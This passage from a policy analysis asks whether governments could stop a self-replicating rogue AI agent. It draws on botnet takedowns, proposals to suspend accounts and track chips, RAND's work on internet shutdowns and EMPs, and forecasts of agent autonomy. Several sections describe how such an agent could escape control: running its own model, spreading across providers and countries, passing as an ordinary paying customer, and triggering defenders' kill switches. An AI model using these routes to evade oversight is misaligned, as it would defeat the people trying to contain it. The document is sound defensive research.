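No single botnet in the table stayed stable in size. Their numbers fell after enforcement, and most then recovered or lost ground to a rival. Removing one botnet leaves vulnerable devices that another can infect. For example, police seized the Rapper Bot botnet in August 2025 and arrested its alleged leader. According to a Lumen engineer quoted in CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, this cleared the way for Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, to reach full strength.

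Botnets as a whole have persisted at a large scale. In June 2026, the Dutch police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre announced that they had found one with at least 17 million devices (NCSC, 2026). In November, Google and its partners dismantled a network of 1.3 million television boxes that came with malware preinstalled. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) says this probably also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other infected systems.

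In the model's terms, this looks more like a population near its ceiling than one that enforcers hold at a few machines. The number of badly protected devices and the demand for what botnets sell may limit botnets' size more than the police do. But nobody has a consistent count over several years, so it is hard to rule out that botnets would be much larger without takedowns.

Some botnets also grow too fast for the enforcement in the example. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports that Aisuru doubled in four weeks to about 500,000 machines, so its *g* was about 0.75 a month. With *E* and *H* at 1,000, a population growing at that rate would run away once it passed about 270 machines. Kimwolf nearly doubled in a single week, which is a *g* of about 3 a month. A population growing that fast would have no stable level unless enforcers could remove the average machine within about ten days, even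 when there were few to find.

Reducing the supply of vulnerable machines seems to have helped against the Kimwolf botnet, which had spread through a flaw in the system of IPIDEA, a company that rents out people's home internet connections. IPIDEA fixed the flaw in December 2025, and a security firm disclosed it in January. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the disclosure had slowed Kimwolf's spread somewhat, although copycat botnets were competing for the same devices. The fix counts as resilience because IPIDEA repaired its own system.

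Resilience is also part of the reason these botnets have been tolerable. Cloudflare blocked about 130 of the largest flooding attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, after the March takedown. Some of that rise came from methods that rely less on botnets. Total attack traffic fell after April, possibly, Cloudflare thinks, because of a 21-country operation against more than 75,000 customers of attack services. That operation may have reduced the botnets' income, which is closer to cutting *g* than to removing machines.

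The best example of a small, long-lasting population is Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003. It still had more than 15,000 infected computers when American and European authorities disrupted it in August 2026, and its operator remains at large. For about eight years it mainly stole cryptocurrency, taking at least $150,000 (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). If it had 15,000 machines throughout, that is a little over a dollar a year from each. A population can survive on very little income if other people pay for its computers, but low income doesn't explain how large it will become.

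### What a self-directing agent would change

Ordinary botnets rely on control servers, which makes them much easier to stop than in the model. The Dutch botnet had 200 servers for at least 17 million devices, so disabling one server could cut off an average of 85,000 machines. A rogue AI whose copies each ran their own model would not need such servers. Enforcers would have to remove its machines one by one, so the limit on how many they could remove in a month would matter far more.

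The Sality botnet is the closest existing case because its infected computers passed orders directly to one another. The security company CrowdStrike dismantled it by feeding the computers false information about which others to contact, which left them unable to receive orders. CrowdStrike called this its most complex botnet takeover. The same approach might stop copies of an AI from coordinating an attack, but each isolated copy could still earn money, break into machines and look for the others.

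Arresting people would also do less to stop a rogue AI than to stop a botnet. The Mozi botnet spread for two years after its developers were arrested, but it couldn't plan a response to the police. The Kimwolf botnet recovered quickly because its human operators kept finding new servers and new ways to spread. Every surviving copy of a self-directing agent could do that work itself.

Criminals have only begun to use AI in this way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in June 2025, Ukraine's cybersecurity agency documented Russian state-sponsored software that requested commands from a language model during attacks. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that uses the Grok model to help it stay on infected computers, but Grok only chooses from a preset list of actions. If such software depends on a model that a company runs, the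 company can cut off the software's access.

An agent that carries its own model avoids that weakness, but it needs much better hardware than a botnet does. Today, nearly all the devices in the largest botnets are too weak to run a capable model, so a rogue AI would have thousands of suitable machines to hijack, compared with millions for Kimwolf. If the limit on its population stayed below about 10,000 machines, enforcers who could remove 1,000 a month might prevent runaway growth. But if small models could soon copy themselves between television boxes, as Zhou and Freeman suggest, that limit could be in the millions.

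## What interdiction would take, and how late it could start

Enforcers who remove a rogue AI's machines one at a time can keep up only while the machines are few or multiply slowly. If enforcers fell behind, governments would have to consider measures that hit many machines at once. The more machines a measure hits, the more it harms people who have nothing to do with the AI.

### Accounts, money and servers

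Closing a cloud account does society almost no harm if the customer really is a rogue AI. But providers will sometimes be wrong, so Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that providers respond in steps. On early signs of trouble, a provider could suspend a login or slow down the customer's GPUs, both of which are easy to undo. If it had strong evidence of a major risk, it could use physical switches in the data center to cut off power, cooling or the network. These are safer than digital switches, which an agent good at hacking might sabotage.

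Identity checks are most useful for large purchases of computing power. Only a few big providers and other wealthy organisations have the hardware to train a leading model, while far more companies can rent out a single machine. These checks could therefore do a lot to stop a rogue AI from training a better model, but little to stop it from running another copy.

Kraprayoon and colleagues propose cutting off money by letting only registered agents open accounts or make payments above a certain size. The same rule could cover anyone who changes cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Some decentralised exchanges would ignore it, but the large ones, which can handle the biggest sums, are more likely to comply.

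The police can seize a server only if they know where it is and have the legal power to take it. American authorities have used a search warrant to remove malware from hundreds of private US systems, but they need another government's help to deal with machines abroad. One researcher estimated that it would cost about $80,000 a month to have a 90% chance of locating a server hidden behind Tor, a volunteer-run network that conceals where its users are. That is 73 times the monthly rent of a $1.50-an-hour machine, although the same effort could probably expose other hidden servers.

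### Tracking AI chips

Interdiction would be easier if governments knew where all the chips were. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tracking every high-end AI chip, much as governments track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with its declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the site between visits.

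Some controls could be built into the chips. A chip can time signals from several known places to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell what country it is in. It could then switch itself off if it had been moved across a border without permission. Chips could also be designed to need a new digital permit periodically to keep running.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed these location checks and permits mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Location checks would often be useless against a rogue AI, because a chip it rents in a licensed data centre is where it is supposed to be. Permits would be more useful, since whoever issued them could turn off any chip regardless of who was using it. They would also be risky, because a mistake or a stolen key could disable thousands of lawful machines.

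Some parts of this system exist. The United States restricts chip exports, and the H100 already has security features that Hendrycks and colleagues think its maker could adapt with a software update. But the scale of smuggling into China shows that, at the end of 2025, governments were still far from knowing where every chip was.

Covering the world's chips would also take time. If every new chip needed a permit from today and the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips with permits would make up about 62% of that compute after one year and 85% after two. But most of the older chips, equivalent to around 50 million H100s, would still be running, and a rogue AI needs only a tiny fraction of them. Software updates could bring some of the older chips under control too. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect perfect security from these features, which they see as an addition to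 export controls.

### Disconnecting networks and hunting copies

If the authorities couldn't pick out individual accounts, they could cut off a whole data centre, or internet providers could discard all traffic from an infected network. This would also stop lawful customers' work, but the damage would stay local.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and a catastrophe is imminent. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, looks for measures that could work globally and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own, and examines specialised AI, a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

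Specialised AI could take two forms. "Digital vermin" would spread between machines and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. A hunter would need enough independence to beat an opponent that adapts while still obeying people, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. Digital vermin should ideally have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

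Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. It could remove far more machines a month from the rogue AI's control than human investigators could. Defenders could also run it on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it can find. But the defensive AI would be another self-spreading program, so if its makers lost control of it, they would have two such programs to contain.

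### Shutting down the internet or damaging electronics

A global internet shutdown would aim to keep the agent from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Disabling the internet's address book.** This is the system that turns website names into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a rogue AI could avoid lookups by using the numbers directly.
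- **Stopping the largest networks from directing traffic.** The American government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
- **Physically disconnecting the internet.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables, either active or planned. Cutting the busiest ones would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still work.

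None of these would remove any copies of the AI. People would have to find and delete the copies without the internet, while banks, emergency services and factories struggled to function without it. A shutdown would make it very hard for the AI to sell its work or rent more machines, so its growth would probably stall. But copies on hijacked machines could keep running and start to spread again once the connection returned.

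A nuclear explosion in space produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage electronics. The pulse is strongest directly below the explosion, and Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75% of the maximum field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

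Even then, the machines might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may have good shielding. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off. A pulse might do more harm to the electricity grid than to the machines, and people depend on the grid as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

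Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, even in combination. If the authorities can identify specific targets, measures such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better, so finding the agent's machines is important even in an extreme emergency.

### How the question of who attacked shaped RAND's exercise

RAND's exercise, which Vermeer also worked on with Smith and colleagues, shows how hard it could be to choose a measure during a crisis. They ran it four times in 2025, each time with 11 to 14 people playing the US president's senior security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and researchers filled the rest. Each session lasted two hours and had two rounds.

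In the first round, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second round was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents had made no demands, and nobody knew what they wanted.

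The players' advice depended mainly on who they thought had attacked. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted a strong response and preparations to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. For a terrorist attack, they wanted an international coalition that included China. For an attack by a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States couldn't realistically prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

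The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, which is purely a resilience measure. Their other two suggestions went beyond resilience: isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, players in every session wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted things that the government would have needed to prepare in advance, including secure communications, a way to shut down selected systems, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue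 AI.

The exercise can't show whether routine interdiction would have worked, because it began after the agents had spread. The players also got a definite answer about the attacker after one week, and real investigators might take longer. The effect of each week's delay depends on how fast the agent spreads. If the number of copies doubled every two months, it would rise by about 8% in a week. If it doubled every 30 hours, like the self-spreading program from Toronto, it would rise almost fiftyfold, as long as there were enough machines to infect.

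### How long it takes to grow a thousandfold

A thousandfold increase takes about 10 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at some growth rates from earlier examples, if nothing slowed the agent down.

| Doubling time | Example | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | The Toronto program on its test network | 12 days |
| 3 weeks | Earns $3.00 an hour, pays $1.50 | 7 months |
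| 2 months | Earns $2.00 an hour, pays $1.50 | 21 months |
| 3 months | Used in the growth argument | 30 months |
| 10 months | Earns $1.60 an hour, pays $1.50 | over 8 years |

Governments have to start preparing for interdiction well before the agent becomes too large for enforcers to control, because they need time to pass laws, hire investigators and reach agreements with other countries. Suppose these preparations take a year. In the earlier example of an agent that doubles every two months, enforcement fails beyond about 2,000 machines. A single copy would reach that number in about 23 months, so the government would have to start preparing by month 11, when there would be about 37 copies.

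The deadline is much easier to meet if the agent grows slowly. If it doubled every 10 months, the same enforcers could cope with up to about 14,000 machines, and one copy would take almost 12 years to reach that number. The government could wait until there were about 6,300 copies before starting its year of preparations.

### When self-sustaining agents might become feasible

How soon governments need to be ready also depends on when an agent will first be able to support itself. Kraprayoon and colleagues forecast a similar milestone: when AI will be able to run hacking campaigns for weeks or months on its own, including getting money and machines and avoiding shutdown. As a rough proxy, they use the date when models will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month, or about 192 working hours.

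Kraprayoon and colleagues start from the length of the tasks that models can already complete and assume that it keeps doubling at the same rate. This gives late 2028 for programming and spring 2030 for hacking. If an agent needed to complete tasks six months long instead, the dates would fall between spring 2030 and early 2032. They call these estimates a sketch, not a precise forecast.

Progress has since sped up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the institute's previous estimate of 8 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

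For tasks beyond hacking, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR, reports that models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks reportedly doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The last two rows of the table repeat Kraprayoon and colleagues' calculation with these newer figures.

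| Type of task | Starting length | Doubling time | When models could complete month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (original) | 6.6 hours, December 2025 | 7 months | late 2028 |
| Hacking (original) | 1.3 hours, mid-2025 | 8 months | spring 2030 |
| METR's tasks (updated) | about 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | summer 2027 |
| Hacking (updated) | 1.3 hours, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | spring 2028 |

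The updated dates are one to two years earlier than the originals. If an agent needs both sets of skills, the later date matters more. That suggests spring 2028, or spring 2029 if the agent must complete six-month tasks. Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet concerns an earlier period, between March and September 2027.

These dates are for the best private models. In a separate analysis, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best on its hacking tests, was 4 to 7 months behind the best private models. If that gap stays the same, anyone could download a model with the necessary hacking ability by late 2028. Such a model might still need many expensive chips to run.

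The calculation could easily be wrong in either direction. AISI had only six hacking tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours, so a forecast about month-long tasks goes far beyond the data. AISI also limited how much text a model could produce on each task, so its results understate what models can do. But a rogue AI would also need judgement to choose customers and avoid attention, and models are still weak at that.

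A 50% success rate may not be enough either. Suppose staying in business for a month counts as one such task. Half the copies would fail every month, so each surviving copy would have to start another to keep the total steady. A population that could do this might last, but a single copy would have about one chance in 4,000 of surviving for a year.

Other assessments from 2026 disagree about how close self-sustaining agents are. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. In April, *Self-Sovereign Agent* called agents that cover their own costs a near-term possibility. In May, Air and colleagues wrote that even people with few resources might soon be able to release agents that copy themselves. In June, *Signals in the Noise* repeated a 2025 prediction that models could replicate fully on their own within a few generations.

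*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, is the most sceptical of the recent assessments. It finds the evidence on replication conflicting and reports a substantial gap between completing the separate steps and replicating under realistic conditions. But its conclusions rest on two studies from 2025. Experiments by Palisade and the Toronto researchers have since narrowed that gap, although neither tested whether an agent could earn enough to cover its costs or evade people looking for it.

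### The narrow window

Kraprayoon and colleagues warn that an agent may become difficult to shut down soon after it becomes able to support itself. One reason is that both depend on largely the same skills. An agent that can find a provider, pay it and set up a working copy can do so again in another country.

Ten copies of an agent, each with a different provider in a different country, might be enough to make it hard to shut down. An agent that started with one copy would have ten after about 7 months if the number doubled every two months, and after almost three years if it doubled every 10 months. The time available to stop it could therefore be long, but an agent that stole a large sum could rent machines for all ten copies on the same day.

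The window could also close before anyone noticed it had opened, because the agent would look like an ordinary paying customer. Kraprayoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in realistic simulated environments and developing ways to control them before such agents exist.

### Acting early on weak evidence or late at high cost

Enforcers who act on weak evidence will punish many innocent customers, but if they wait for clear proof, they may need measures that harm millions of people. Which mistake is worse depends on how harmful the measure is and whether they can undo it.

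In the earlier invented example, a cloud provider's test wrongly flags about 10,000 customers. If closing each of their accounts costs the customer $1,000, the total is $10 million. If a later emergency shutdown would cost $10 billion, closing the accounts is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that emergency by more than 0.1 percentage points. Repeating the test every month for a year would raise that threshold to 1.2 percentage points. If the provider instead suspended accounts for an hour while it checked them, each mistake might cost far less than $1,000, so the provider could justify acting on weaker evidence.

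The same reasoning is a strong argument against using extreme measures early. Suppose shutting down the internet would do $1 trillion of damage and there was a 1% chance that a dangerous rogue AI existed. Even if the shutdown was certain to stop the AI, it would be worthwhile only if the AI would otherwise do more than $100 trillion of damage. Since a shutdown probably wouldn't remove the AI, the case for it would be weaker still.

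Governments can also prepare without acting against anyone. They can write the laws, train investigators, agree with other countries on how to handle requests for help, and set up the channel to China that RAND's players wanted. Vermeer argues that planning with other countries before a crisis would give governments more options than any of them has alone.

Preparation also lets a government wait for better evidence. In the example of an agent that doubles every two months, a government that needed a year to get ready would have to start when there were about 37 copies. If it needed only a month, it could wait until there were about 1,400. Investigators would then have far more evidence to find and would be less likely to mistake an ordinary customer for a rogue AI.
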